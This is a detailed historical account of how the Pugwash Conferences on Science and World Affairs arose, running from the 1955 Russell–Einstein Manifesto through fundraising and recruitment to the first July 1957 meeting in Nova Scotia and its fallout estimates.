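# The Founding of the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, 1955–1961

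## The 1955 manifesto and its call for a conference

The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs are a series of private meetings at which scientists from rival countries discuss nuclear weapons and other dangers of war. The first took place in July 1957 in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia, Canada. Twenty-two scientists and scholars came from ten countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and China. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell and the Polish-born physicist Joseph Rotblat organised the meeting, and the industrialist Cyrus Eaton paid for it. In 1995 the Pugwash organisation and Rotblat shared the Nobel Peace Prize.

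The conferences originated in a statement on the danger of nuclear war, now known as the Russell–Einstein Manifesto, that Bertrand Russell released in London on 9 July 1955. Eleven intellectuals signed it, including Albert Einstein, who signed a week before his death. It opens with an appeal to scientists to hold a conference. Russell had not wanted one, and historians who have read the correspondence trace the appeal to the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a communist.

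### The Bravo test and a meeting at the BBC

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, in a test code-named Castle Bravo. The bomb that destroyed Hiroshima in 1945 drew its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei. In a hydrogen bomb, a fission explosion supplies the heat that makes light nuclei fuse, and the fusion multiplies the yield. Bravo's yield was 15 megatons, a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Fallout, the radioactive material that settles after a nuclear explosion, came down on people in the Marshall Islands and on the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, which was well outside the official exclusion zone. One of the crew later died.

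Six weeks later, on 13 April, the BBC broadcast a television programme about the new weapon. Russell discussed its ethics with the Archbishop of York. Rotblat, who described himself as the youngest and least known of the guests, explained the physics. He recalled in *Bertrand Russell and the Pugwash Movement* (1998) that he and Russell first talked at the dinner for the participants.

Rotblat grew up in poverty in Poland and became a nuclear physicist. He joined the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, and left in 1944, when it became clear that Germany had given up its own attempt. By 1954 he was studying what radiation does to living things.

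Russell, a logician and Nobel laureate in literature, turned 82 that year. He had spent four months in prison for opposing Britain's part in the First World War. But in the late 1940s he wanted the West to threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of nuclear energy, though scholars still argue about how far he would have gone. He also wrote for a series of anti-communist booklets that a branch of the British Foreign Office secretly subsidised, a connection the historian Andrew Bone examines in *Bertrand Russell as Cold War Propagandist* (2005). The first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, slowly changed his view of the Cold War. Russell himself attributed his softening towards communism to two later events, Stalin's death in 1953 and the Bikini test.

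After the broadcast Rotblat discovered that he had misinformed his audience. He had repeated the official account that the bomb had two stages, fission and then fusion. Such a bomb would be "clean", producing vastly more heat and blast than the Hiroshima bomb but very little extra radioactivity. A few months later he met Yasushi Nishiwaki, a Japanese scientist whose measurements of the radioactivity on the *Lucky Dragon* did not fit a two-stage bomb. Rotblat worked out that there must have been a third stage, in which fast neutrons from the fusion split layers of uranium-238 and increased the radioactivity by nearly the same factor as the blast. He published this although the British government tried to stop him. He also kept Russell informed, and by his account these findings added to Russell's growing alarm.

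### From a broadcast to a manifesto

On 23 December 1954 Russell gave a BBC radio talk, "Man's Peril", to perhaps seven million listeners. He described what a war with hydrogen bombs would do and asked his audience to think as human beings before they thought as partisans. His one practical proposal, a modest one, was that neutral states set up a commission of scientists to report on the effects of nuclear war, according to McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest*.

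Max Born, a German physicist who had just received a Nobel Prize, was among those who wrote to Russell. Nickerson, in *Taking a Stand* (2013), quotes Born's letter of 21 January 1955 from Russell's papers. Born felt responsible for what physics had "collectively done", although he had never worked on nuclear weapons himself. He proposed that Nobel laureates from several countries sign a statement in the spirit of the broadcast, and he listed names. Russell had issued a general warning, but Born thought physicists would need to suggest something more positive.

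Russell took up the idea of a statement and wrote to Einstein on 11 February. Einstein was enthusiastic and told him to take the lead. The earliest version of the manifesto is a heavily corrected typescript of "Man's Peril", according to Bone's earlier article, *Russell and the Communist-Aligned Peace Movement in the Mid-1950s* (2001). On 5 April Russell had a text ready for Einstein and seventeen other scientists. In a reply dated 11 April, Einstein called it an "excellent statement". He died on 18 April. Russell heard the news from the captain of his flight from Rome to Paris. He feared that the project was over until he found Einstein's letter at his hotel.

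Einstein's signature greatly raised the manifesto's standing, but it also meant that Russell could not change the substance of the text without giving up Einstein's name. Joliot-Curie accepted this when he met Russell in Paris on 21 April, but he kept asking for changes until the eve of publication. Geoffrey Roberts, who worked in Russian and British archives for his chapter in Kraft and Sachse's *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy* (2020), found evidence that may explain why. In May Joliot-Curie told Ilya Ehrenburg, a Soviet writer and leading figure in the communist peace movement, that Russell's corrections had brought pacifist elements into the text, and asked whether he should break off the talks. Ehrenburg passed the question to Moscow, where officials asked for more details and an explanation of Russell's aims. By 17 June Russell was exasperated enough to suggest that he and Joliot-Curie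 publish separate statements. They instead added Joliot-Curie's reservations as notes and left the text unchanged. Joliot-Curie's colleague Pierre Biquard came from Paris and signed for him.

The other signatories were Born, Rotblat, the physicists Percy Bridgman, Leopold Infeld, Cecil Powell and Hideki Yukawa, the geneticist Hermann Muller and the chemist Linus Pauling. All eleven except Infeld and Rotblat had already won Nobel Prizes. Born's name was missing at the launch because Russell had mistaken a hesitant letter from him for a refusal. Russell later apologised and corrected the omission.

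In the manifesto, the signatories write as members of the human species, whose survival is in doubt. They support an agreement to renounce nuclear weapons because it would ease tension and lessen the fear of surprise attack, but they consider it only a first step. They want to end war itself because, they argue, governments will certainly use nuclear weapons in any future world war, whatever they have promised. They close with a resolution urging governments to admit publicly that a world war cannot further their purposes, and to settle their disputes peacefully. In the text that the Nuclear Museum reproduces, the resolution begins with the words "We invite this Congress", although no congress existed, because the drafters had written it for the meeting they were calling for.

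Russell read the text to the press at Caxton Hall in Westminster, not at the Guildhall. The Russell Archives' catalogue record (1995) shows that a typed transcript of the press conference, which Russell corrected, has Caxton Hall in its title. Rotblat, who was there, names the same hall. Russell had expected a "damp squib" and booked a small room. As word spread, the organisers moved to a larger room and finally to the largest in the building, which they filled. Rotblat chaired the press conference because Russell wanted someone beside him who could answer technical questions about the bomb. Russell had tracked Rotblat down on holiday in an Irish village by calling the police station, which had the only telephone there.

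### Why an anti-communist wanted communist signatures

The reporters were especially interested in the signatories' politics. Joliot-Curie was a member of the French Communist Party and president of the World Peace Council, the international body that headed the communist-led peace movement. Infeld worked in communist Poland and was one of the council's vice-presidents. Powell was a leading member of the World Federation of Scientific Workers, over which Joliot-Curie also presided. Many people in the West regarded such bodies as front organisations, which present themselves as independent but serve a party or government. Barnett and Smith's *'Peace with a Capital P'* (2017) shows that, until the mid-1950s, the suspicion in Britain extended to peace campaigners with no such ties.

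Russell took the risk deliberately. His central claim was that neither side could any longer get what it wanted by a great war, and this claim was useless unless people on both sides believed it. If only western scientists signed, communists would dismiss it as western propaganda, and the west would likewise dismiss a statement signed only by communists. He wrote to Joliot-Curie in February 1955 that the signatories must have "no common political complexion", and in June that without both camps a large part of the purpose would be lost. Biquard remembered him saying in Paris that he wanted to work with Joliot-Curie "precisely because" he was a communist. When allies warned Russell later that year that the communists would use him, he answered that he would be using them just as much.

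The communist movement's main demand was a ban on nuclear weapons. Russell thought a ban on its own nearly worthless, since states would build the bombs again once a war had begun. He still added the paragraph welcoming such an agreement to the manifesto by hand, and admitted to Muller that he had done so to conciliate communist opinion. Muller signed only after Russell let him state his reservations in a footnote.

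Joliot-Curie was less obedient to Moscow than his critics assumed. In January 1955 he had told a meeting of the World Peace Council's leadership that nuclear war could destroy all human life, which was also the manifesto's premise. The Soviet premier, Georgy Malenkov, had said much the same a year earlier, but his rivals were now attacking the idea as defeatist, and Soviet delegates received urgent instructions to make Joliot-Curie retract his statement. According to Ehrenburg, Joliot-Curie was ready to resign rather than do so.

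Russell could not get a signature from the Soviet Union. He had invited the physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn, an old friend of Joliot-Curie's, and a Chinese and an Indian scientist, but none of them signed. In a reply sent to the party leadership for approval on 25 June, Skobeltsyn proposed that the signatories meet to agree on a text. This was no longer possible because Einstein had died.

Born and the German chemist Otto Hahn prepared a similar appeal but, unlike Russell, sought signatures only from laureates of western outlook. It came out six days after Russell's. Infeld had advised Born, when they met in Berlin, that a warning would be more valuable without known communists among its signatories. Russell welcomed the appeal and regretted the missing signatures.

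### Who asked for a conference

Scientists had organised themselves well before 1955. The Federation of American Scientists, which grew out of groups formed after Hiroshima, campaigned for international control of nuclear energy. The Atomic Scientists' Association, founded in 1946, did similar work in Britain on a smaller scale, and Rotblat was its executive vice-president. In 1949, Americans also founded the Society for Social Responsibility in Science to help prevent any further use of the bomb. The communist-led World Federation of Scientific Workers, founded in 1946, linked scientists' unions and associations in many countries.

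Joliot-Curie had led that last federation from the start. He and his wife Irène had won the Nobel Prize for Chemistry in 1935 for discovering artificial radioactivity. He joined the Communist Party in 1942, while active in the Resistance, and after the war he ran France's atomic energy commission. The government dismissed him in April 1950, after he told a party congress that communist scientists would give no part of their science to a war against the Soviet Union.

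Roberts argues that the conference was the idea of Joliot-Curie and his federation, and he cites a series of earlier calls for one. At the federation's assembly in 1951, Infeld, who later signed the manifesto, called for a conference on "science for peace" under a politically mixed committee independent of the federation. The executive repeated the call in 1952. The 1953 assembly asked for a broad meeting on weapons of mass destruction, and in September 1954 the executive declared such a meeting its most important task. On 4 January 1955, the physicist Eric Burhop of University College London sent a circular, drafted with Joliot-Curie, to a hundred scientists around the world. He proposed an international meeting to draw up a public warning by eminent people of widely different views. Roberts wonders whether Born had received this circular before he wrote to Russell. That is possible, but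 Born explained in his letter that he had wanted to do something for peace ever since he heard of his prize.

Joliot-Curie put the plan to Russell on 31 January. Russell preferred to issue a statement first. He told Einstein that a large conference would take too long to organise and run into trouble over visas, and that the delegates would spoil the effect by disagreeing in public. He thought a handful of very eminent men could do more.

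By 5 April, two months later, Russell had met Burhop on Joliot-Curie's advice to go over the draft. The version of that date no longer mentions the neutral commission of inquiry, and the first sentence of its new opening paragraph declares that "scientists should assemble in conference". Bone examined the typescript and found this paragraph on the back of a sheet, in handwriting that was not Russell's and was possibly Burhop's, with corrections by Russell. Russell had hoped that India would sponsor the commission, but the Indian government backed out in late March. Losing his own practical proposal may have made him more receptive to the conference, which Joliot-Curie was pressing on him at the time.

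Rotblat gave a different account in *The Early Days of Pugwash* (2001). He recalled that he and Eugene Rabinowitch, the Russian-born biophysicist who edited the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, had begun preparing a conference with Soviet scientists soon after Stalin's death. They met several times and had an agenda by 1955. Rotblat still credited Russell with starting the movement, and said that Russell had intended from the outset to call for a conference as well as issue a warning.

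Most of this is consistent. Letters from 1954 confirm that Rotblat and Rabinowitch were planning a meeting, though Roberts infers from them that the two had in mind a more technical and more western meeting than the federation did. The two efforts were also connected. Burhop was secretary of the association in which Rotblat was executive vice-president, and the federation's officers had been in touch with Rotblat and Rabinowitch about their plans. But letters from February 1955 contradict one part of Rotblat's account, since they show Russell arguing against a conference. Roberts relies in places on a memoir that Burhop wrote in the late 1960s, and Burhop had good reason to remember the federation's part generously. But the February letters and the typescript do not depend on anyone's memory, and Nickerson, working from Russell's papers, also concludes that the manifesto includes the call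 because of Joliot-Curie.

Rotblat's tribute to Russell still makes sense if it refers to the sponsorship Russell supplied. Both groups had struggled to recruit scientists outside the communist movement, who were reluctant to join anything that western governments might consider hostile. Burhop recalled that the federation could find no sponsor who was both eminent and impartial enough. Russell and Einstein met both requirements, and with their names attached, a proposal that had circulated among communist scientists for four years became one that Pauling and Bridgman would sign.

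On 10 September 1955, two months after reading the appeal aloud at Caxton Hall, Russell wrote to Rotblat that he was "not wholly convinced of the necessity of such a conference". He added that, in any case, it was not his business to organise it.

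## Finding a place, the money and the participants

Russell had doubts in September 1955 because Hermann Muller had recently declined his request to recruit scientists in the United States. Muller wrote that Americans would suspect anyone who met with delegates from communist countries, so the task called for people whom the government trusted, and he was not one of them.

Burhop and Rotblat carried on regardless, and at the end of October they drafted a letter proposing a committee of eminent scientists from East and West to organise a large conference. Russell showed the draft to Max Born, who consulted Otto Hahn. Born thought the international situation unfavourable, and Hahn expected most American scientists to stay away because they would think it a communist venture. Russell backed off again. Burhop then argued, as Roberts relates in his chapter in Kraft and Sachse, that the committee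 of twenty or thirty members would be worth assembling even if no large conference followed, and this smaller plan survived.

### New Delhi

Powell, who chaired the executive of the World Federation of Scientific Workers, set out for the Far East in February 1956 to discuss the plan with Hideki Yukawa in Japan. He stopped first in India, where he talked with scientists and the prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru. Afterwards he wrote a memorandum proposing that the Indian government sponsor a small gathering just before the Indian Science Congress of January 1957. The Indians welcomed the idea, as did Russell, who had wanted a neutral sponsor since "Man's Peril".

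Accounts disagree about the planned date of the meeting. Rotblat remembered December 1956, while Roberts gives January 1957. Summaries of Russell's letters in BRACERS's *Notes*, part of the Russell Archives' catalogue, explain most of the discrepancy. The draft invitation of July 1956 and Russell's letter of 29 August to the Danish physicist Niels Bohr both gave December. But an appeal for travel money, listed in BRACERS's *Record Detail for 7507* (2014), gives 9–12 January. (The catalogue prints the year as 1959, which must be a slip for 1957.) The organisers probably invited people for December and then moved the meeting to January, the month Powell had originally wanted.

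By October about twenty of some thirty invited scientists had accepted. The Soviet replies were slow. That month Aleksandr Topchiev of the Soviet Academy of Sciences was in Britain for the opening of a nuclear power station, and Russell and Powell met him in Chirk, a Welsh village near Russell's home. Topchiev reported to Moscow that he had promised nothing. Rotblat later heard that the academy's president and Dmitri Skobeltsyn would come after all, with two more Russians they had suggested. He told Russell, "My worry now is whether we shall get enough Americans".

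At the end of October 1956 Israel, Britain and France invaded Egypt, which had nationalised the Suez Canal that summer, and within days Soviet troops were crushing an uprising in Hungary. In November the organisers postponed the New Delhi meeting until Easter. On 11 December Burhop told his contacts in the federation that the reasons were mainly financial, although the crises would also have made travel to India very difficult. Rotblat, however, blamed the two crises, and most later accounts repeat his explanation.

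Burhop's explanation is the better one. He wrote at the time and had done much of the organising, whereas Rotblat was looking back after forty years. The shortage of money also came before the invasion and, unlike the invasion, explains why the meeting did not take place in New Delhi at Easter. Rotblat recalled that support from India was "no longer available" by then, but a letter Powell was drafting in March 1957 suggests that India had not pulled out. It was to tell Nehru that the organisers had moved the meeting, and Powell hoped to approach the Indian authorities again if the meeting succeeded.

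### £8,000

Nehru had offered hospitality, but the organisers still needed £8,000 for fares. The federation offered £500, which Rotblat refused because he was sure that any mention of the federation would keep the Americans away, or at least Eugene Rabinowitch, whom he particularly wanted. Burhop accepted that Rotblat was sincere but complained that opportunities were being missed, and thought the chance of a meeting in India was no better than even.

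Rotblat preferred to ask rich individuals for money, and Russell signed the letters. When advisers suggested the Aga Khan, Russell did not object, though he doubted that anything would come of it. Russell offered £50 himself. Burhop visited Howard Samuel, a relation by marriage of a French friend, and received a cheque for £100 towards the roughly £8,000 they needed.

Aristotle Onassis, the Greek shipping magnate, could have paid the whole sum, and he was willing to contribute if the scientists met in Monte Carlo. On 19 November 1956, according to BRACERS's *Record Detail for 132216* (2019), Russell asked Onassis's company whether he would still contribute if the meeting took place somewhere else. The reply of 31 December, summarised in BRACERS's *Record Detail for 132215*, was that Onassis stood by his condition. Rotblat recalled that Russell turned Onassis down, saying that he wanted nothing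 to do with his money. The surviving correspondence does not support this account, although Russell may have made the remark after the December reply.

He wrote to Cyrus Eaton on the same day as he wrote to Onassis.

### The man from Pugwash

Eaton was a native of Pugwash who left to study at McMaster University in Ontario. Through his family he met John D. Rockefeller, the oil magnate, and he went into business in Cleveland, Ohio. He made about $100 million in utilities, cars and steel and lost most of it in the Depression. In the early 1940s he staked $40 million on an iron mine in northern Ontario, where the ore lay under a lake, and became rich again. By the mid-1950s he headed the Chesapeake and Ohio Railway. As Nickerson notes, the press treated him as a symbol of capitalism, which made his views on foreign policy more newsworthy. He thought American politicians were bad at dealing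 with the rest of the world, and he was on friendly terms with Soviet leaders. In November 1956 he told a Toronto newspaper that humanity stood a very good chance of exterminating itself, and that he would like to see what the world's scholars could suggest.

He had already begun to bring scholars together. He owned a large house in Pugwash, which one of his sisters had run as a guesthouse and tearoom, and in December 1954 he announced that he would turn it into a retreat for intellectuals called the Thinkers' Lodge. The first group, which included the British biologist Julian Huxley, came in the summer of 1955. They discussed nuclear energy, Byzantine architecture and the place of bread and steel in civilisation. Between the morning discussions they played croquet, went boating and ate lobster.

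The next summer Eaton hosted a meeting on liberal education and then a more ambitious one on the Middle East, held just after Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal. *Patronage Impossible* (Sachse, 2020) lists the second meeting's eleven guests, who included Heinrich Brüning, a former German chancellor, a political scientist from Beijing, a metallurgist from the Soviet Academy of Sciences, an official of the US State Department and a scholar from the Hebrew University in Jerusalem. After the guests had quarrelled for three days, Eaton cancelled a day's sessions and took everyone out on the river. The meeting was a useful rehearsal for July 1957 because it established that Canada would admit Soviet and Chinese visitors to a private house in Nova Scotia.

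Eaton had first written to Russell on 13 July 1955, four days after the launch of the manifesto. He asked whether he could help by "anonymously financing" a meeting of Russell's group at Pugwash. Sachse describes the offer as conditional on that location, and Russell's circle came to remember it that way. But Roberts quotes another line from the letter, in which Eaton said he would be happy to assist if some other place were more convenient. The condition appeared only in September 1956, when Russell asked Eaton for a contribution towards a meeting in New Delhi, and Eaton declined and repeated his invitation to Pugwash.

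Nobody took up Eaton's offer in 1955, although it came with fewer conditions then. Rotblat said that some of the organisers thought the letter was a hoax, because British children knew Captain Pugwash as a cartoon pirate, and that plans for a conference in India already existed. The second reason cannot be right for the summer of 1955, because Powell did not discuss the matter with Nehru until the following year. Even Thinkers Lodge's *Our History*, which also gives India as the reason, adds that the New Delhi plan took about a year to form. A simpler explanation is that Eaton was offering to pay for a conference that no one had begun to organise and that Russell did not yet want.

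By the end of 1956 Russell did want Eaton's offer. On 3 December Eaton answered Russell's letter of 19 November. He wrote that Easter was impossible because of the Nova Scotian climate, proposed the end of June, and agreed "completely" that the communist countries had to take part. On 7 January 1957 he cabled a formal invitation. Rotblat, Powell and Burhop had just met to consider the offer, and on 9 January Rotblat wrote to Russell advising him to accept. McMaster University's *there are many advantages in holding the meeting in Canada* reproduces the letter. Russell was willing to cable at once but had to ask for Eaton's address, because he had passed all of Eaton's letters on to Rotblat.

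It bothered the three scientists that Eaton, who had once offered to pay anonymously, now had ideas about publicity. Rotblat therefore drafted a second, longer letter for Russell to sign, asking Eaton to leave all publicity to the delegates. The organisers also insisted that nobody should confuse their meeting with Eaton's own seminars, and that they alone would decide on the proceedings. Eaton would provide the house and pay for travel and lodging.

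He kept to these terms fairly well before the conference. On 22 May, according to BRACERS's *Record Detail for 117009*, he approved the programme and the list of participants that Rotblat had sent him, and asked only whether someone from McGill University in Montreal might be useful. Two weeks later he suggested the physicist John Foster, who came. Rotblat had already thought of inviting a Canadian "in deference to Mr. Eaton", so this was hardly an imposition. Still, the scientists were sending their patron the guest list, and he felt free to add to it. The terms also didn't stop him from talking to newspapers about the guests at his house, and the later trouble began with this.

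### Sixty-four invitations

The change of place did not solve the shortage of American participants. In February 1957 Rotblat told Russell that there were "far too few" of them, and suggested holding back an invitation to another Russian until more had accepted. In March he proposed inviting the chairman of the Federation of American Scientists and asking Muller, who had refused once, to reconsider. On 29 April he reported a "very poor response" and admitted that this worried him more than money did. The latest batch of letters had brought no replies. He wondered whether to send cables, and proposed inviting Brock Chisholm, a Canadian psychiatrist who had headed the World Health Organization, and trying Hahn once more. Burhop telegraphed Moscow for the names of the Soviet scientists. Invitations were still going out to Americans in early July, days before the conference opened.

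Nickerson gives the final count as 64 invitations, 30 acceptances and 22 arrivals. Rotblat later explained that many of those who refused had other engagements. Linus Pauling, for one, had promised to lecture in France. Some feared that the conference had hidden political motives, and a small minority thought scientists had no business meddling in such matters.

That is Rotblat's summary of letters that he and Powell received. Nickerson worked from Russell's papers, which hold different letters, written in 1955 by scientists explaining why they would not sign the manifesto. These are only indirect evidence about 1957, because signing a public statement that Russell could no longer alter was a much greater commitment than attending a private discussion. The cancer researcher Alexander Haddow declined to sign, but in the autumn of 1956 he told a colleague that he would gladly join discussions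 anywhere if they were representative and useful. Muller signed the manifesto but refused the first invitation, although he later came to Pugwash.

### Why scientists would not sign

Nickerson sorts the objections into five kinds, one of which was that everybody already knew the dangers. Bohr wrote in March 1955 that the perils were "common knowledge" and asked "what relevant new information" a declaration could contain. Lord Adrian, a physiologist and Master of Trinity College, Cambridge, thought that a war with hydrogen bombs would plainly return the world to the dark ages, and that this "doesn't need scientists to point out". The American chemist Harold Urey told the *New York Times* much the same.

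Bohr and Adrian also feared that a private initiative would interfere with official ones. The United Nations was about to hold a large conference in Geneva on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, where scientists from many countries would meet for open discussion. National committees in Britain and the United States were studying radiation, and Adrian wanted them to finish first. Haddow preferred a permanent scientific council within the United Nations.

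A third group of objections concerned the scientists' own standing. Homi Bhabha, the Indian nuclear physicist, was helping to collect data on the effects of nuclear weapons and thought that committing himself in advance would "prejudice this work". He was willing to consider a statement once the work was complete. Adrian was informally advising bodies investigating the tests and wished to remain impartial.

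Wolfgang Pauli, the Austrian theoretical physicist, doubted that the plan could work. He knew how widely physicists disagreed on these questions and did not expect many of them to accept Russell's resolution. Even if they did, he thought scientists alone were too narrow a group to exert moral force on governments.

The last objection was to the involvement of communists. Manne Siegbahn, a Swedish physicist, wrote that the eastern side had misused peace resolutions and peace conferences for propaganda. He argued that another resolution would achieve little, because every government said it wanted peace, and would do harm if the communists exploited it. Urey did not object to communists from communist countries but disliked those from democracies, and mentioned Benedict Arnold, the American general who defected to the British in the War of Independence. Hahn feared that communist co-signatories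 would damage the separate appeal he was preparing with Born.

### Russell's case for an unofficial meeting

In his invitation of August 1956, Russell gave four reasons for meeting outside official channels. First, official delegates, including those on the United Nations' scientific committees, could not say everything they thought. Second, official bodies were too slow for such an urgent problem. Third, a statement from scientists "who represent nobody, but follow only the dictates of their own consciences" might reach more people than an official one. Fourth, an unofficial meeting could bridge the division between communists and their opponents. The letter for Pugwash, excerpted in BRACERS's *Record Detail for 131287*, added that the proceedings would be private, so that participants could speak frankly without fear of misquotation.

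The first two reasons are a good reply to those who preferred to leave the matter to the United Nations, because a guest in a private house, unlike a delegate under instructions, can try out a concession to see how the other side reacts. The same reasons are a weaker reply to Adrian, who wanted time to gather evidence and so saw the slowness of the committees as a merit.

Privacy should have reassured Bhabha, since he could have joined the discussion without committing himself in public. But Russell also hoped for a statement that would reach a wide audience, and anyone who signed it would be making the kind of public commitment Bhabha wanted to avoid. The invitation did not make clear whether privacy or the public statement took priority.

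It also had no answer to the objections of Bohr and Pauli, which were harder to meet together than separately. In July 1955 Russell had told Muller that a conference should not discuss how to avoid war, because scientists had no special competence in politics. If they only described what a nuclear war would do, they could probably agree, which would answer half of Pauli's objection, but they would be repeating what Bohr said everyone knew. To say something new they would have to discuss the control of weapons, where Pauli expected them to disagree. The only way to find out whether they would was to hold the meeting, and Rotblat recalled that the organisers thought it more likely than not to break up in disagreement.

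Russell's fourth reason answered the objection to including communists by making their inclusion the purpose of the meeting. This was a fair reply to Hahn, who was worried about appearances, but it did not answer Siegbahn's point, since a government that used peace conferences for propaganda could use this one too. The claim that participants would represent only themselves was also doubtful for the Soviet scientists, because the organisers were asking Moscow which of them would come.

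The organisers could keep the federation out of sight. Burhop assured a colleague in 1956 that nothing about the meeting would indicate that any organisation had helped to call it, and that he himself would attend as a member of the staff. This made it easier to recruit Americans. The federation did not pay for the conference or control it, but one of its officers had done much of the organising, and another, Powell, would help run the sessions. A scientist who stayed at home because he suspected that a communist-led body was involved in the invitation would have been right about its involvement.

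## The first conference, July 1957

Burhop went to Pugwash as a member of the scientific staff, as he had said he would. Russell feared that such a well-known left-winger would harm the project, and Burhop's name is not on the official list of participants. That list, among the papers of the Pugwash Conference (1958), includes 22 people, all men. Seven came from the United States, three each from the Soviet Union and Japan, two each from Britain and Canada, and one each from Australia, Austria, China, France and Poland. Fourteen were physicists. The rest were two chemists, two biophysicists, a geneticist, a physician, a psychiatrist and a lawyer.

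The Americans included Muller, Rabinowitch and Paul Doty, chairman of the Federation of American Scientists, so Rotblat's late invitations had worked. Leo Szilard, the Hungarian-born physicist who had built the first nuclear reactor with Enrico Fermi, also attended. Aleksandr Topchiev, the organic chemist whom Russell had met in Wales, led the Soviet group, which included Dmitri Skobeltsyn, who had not signed the manifesto, and the biophysicist Aleksandr Kuzin. The physicist Zhou Peiyuan, vice-rector of Peking University, came from China.

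Hideki Yukawa, who had signed the manifesto, brought two other physicists from Tokyo, Sin-Itiro Tomonaga and Iwao Ogawa. In their final statement, the participants thanked the Japanese publisher Yasaburo Shimonaka for "valuable assistance" but did not explain what he had done.

Including Burhop raises the total from 22 participants to 23. Anne Eaton (1957), who was still Anne Kinder when Cyrus Eaton asked her to be his hostess that summer, counted 24 men in a letter to her father. The two extra men were almost certainly Burhop and Vladimir Pavlichenko, Topchiev's secretary and interpreter. Both appear in the group photograph that Rotblat published in 2001, and its caption, which also lists people missing from the picture, names exactly 24 people besides Cyrus Eaton. Kraft and Sachse (2020), in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, keep the total of 22 but count four Soviet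 participants, who must include Pavlichenko. None of these totals includes Ruth Adams, Rabinowitch's assistant, although Rotblat recalled that she helped to organise the conference and took part in the discussions. The final statement has only 20 names because Szilard and the Canadian physicist John Foster did not sign it.

### Four days in a Masonic hall

The visitors from abroad flew to Montreal and on to New Brunswick in Eaton's private plane, then travelled several hours by road. Eaton had three private railway cars parked at the village station as extra bedrooms, and the Soviet group slept in one of them. Everyone ate in a converted lobster factory on the wharf. As at Eaton's earlier seminars, guests played croquet, and he took them out on the water.

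The sessions took place in the village's Masonic hall. Nickerson places them in a one-room schoolhouse, perhaps because the hall served as a nursery school in winter. Anne Eaton, who took notes at the back, saw a blackboard full of equations, with a border of painted birds and flowers.

By her account, the first gathering, in the big living room of the Thinkers' Lodge, began with minutes of silence. Szilard broke it by comparing the world's situation to that of Athens and Sparta, without saying who was Athens, and waited for the whispered translations. He then described how he had tried to stop the United States from using the bomb on Japan and had proposed inviting Japanese commanders to watch it explode over an uninhabited island. Yukawa translated this for Tomonaga and Ogawa.

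This was probably the informal session of 6 July listed in Thinkers Lodge Histories' *Index*, which reproduces the contents of the conference proceedings. That session would explain why the Pugwash Conference's press release (1957) dates the meeting from 6 July, while another copy, its *Statement of International Meeting of Scientists at Pugwash, Canada, July 1957* (1957), dates it from 7 July.

The conference formally opened on 7 July, when, according to McMaster University's *The First Pugwash Conference*, a recorded message from Russell was played. Russell was 85 and not well enough to travel. In about eight minutes he recounted the history of the manifesto, set out his hopes for the meeting, and named Powell and Rotblat as his deputies. The text went to the press the next day, and newspapers printed excerpts while the scientists were still meeting.

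The discussions were closed, and the scientists' statement was not to be released until 11 July. Rotblat later said that Pugwash kept journalists out of its working meetings because original ideas often seem half-baked when first proposed, and nobody would risk them in front of the press. Everyone also attended as an individual so that they could speak more freely than official delegates, as Russell had argued in his invitation.

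The conference used the agenda that Rotblat and Rabinowitch had worked out before the manifesto, and many participants brought papers. Three committees each took one subject: the hazards of nuclear energy in war and peace, the control of nuclear weapons, and the responsibility of scientists. They worked late, and Powell then chaired the sessions that turned their reports into a joint statement.

The organisers had feared that the meeting would break up in disagreement, but it did not. Rotblat believed that this was because the participants were scientists, who trusted one another's integrity because of their published work and approached political problems in the same spirit. Anne Eaton also mentioned respect for scientific integrity but gave most of the credit to Powell, who restated each man's opinion until he felt that the others had understood it.

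The hospitality probably helped too. On the first evening the Soviet guests cautiously drank ginger ale, and Topchiev asked for a game of croquet. He did not know the move in which a player drives an opponent's ball away, and he wondered whether it was proper to do this to his host. After consulting Kuzin, he knocked Eaton's ball beyond the apple trees. By the end of the conference the Soviets had brought out vodka and caviar. Anne Eaton remarked to Szilard that the men seemed to trust each other even if they did not trust each other's governments. Szilard asked in reply "who trusts his own government", let alone anyone else's.

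### A hundred thousand cases

The committee on radiation produced the most definite results. Its members compared calculations made separately in Britain, Japan, the United States and the Soviet Union, and found that the results agreed well on the amount of fallout from nuclear tests and on its effects. Rotblat recalled that the western and Soviet scientists had seemed at first to disagree about the size of the hazard, but soon found that they differed more in approach than in substance.

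The committee's estimate concerned strontium-90, a radioactive fission product that the body absorbs into bone. The committee assumed that cases of leukaemia and bone cancer rise in proportion to the radiation dose, even when the dose is very small. On that assumption, the tests of the previous six years would raise the incidence of the two diseases by about 1 per cent over the next few decades. The world could expect roughly ten million cases in thirty years without any tests, so the increase came to about 100,000. The committee warned that the true figure might be several times larger or smaller.

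They expected genetic mutations to injure about as many people again, spread over many generations.

The assumption about small doses was controversial. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's wartime scientific adviser, had attacked Rotblat in the House of Lords for claiming that even small doses carried a risk of cancer. The committee wrote only that "some evidence" suggested such a risk.

The committee also considered how to judge the number of people fallout would harm. In countries with advanced medicine, the average person received considerably more radiation from X-rays than from fallout, but X-rays bring benefits that can be weighed against the harm. Fallout reached people everywhere, whether or not they or their governments had approved of the tests, and the committee concluded that the usual criteria for an acceptable risk could not apply. No one would be able to identify the victims, because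 their illnesses would look the same as those with other causes.

The joint statement omits this reasoning and the figure of 100,000. In the main text, the scientists described the hazard from tests as small compared with natural hazards and recommended "close attention" to it. The main text and the appendix are both consistent with an increase of 1 per cent, but a journalist who read only the main text would have thought the hazard much smaller than one who read the appendix.

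Nuclear tests were a more immediate concern for the Japanese participants than for most of the others. Tomonaga, who gave a paper on radiation studies in Japan, told the conference that the Japanese people's fear of radioactivity from tests was stronger than their anti-American feeling over Hiroshima.

The committee's estimates for war were much cruder. Radiation from a war would do thousands of times more damage than radiation from the tests had. Blast, heat and immediate radiation would kill hundreds of millions of people in the warring countries. If the bombs were "dirty", local fallout would probably kill hundreds of millions more later, and large areas would become uninhabitable. The scientists added in their joint statement that "clean" bombs would cause just as many immediate deaths.

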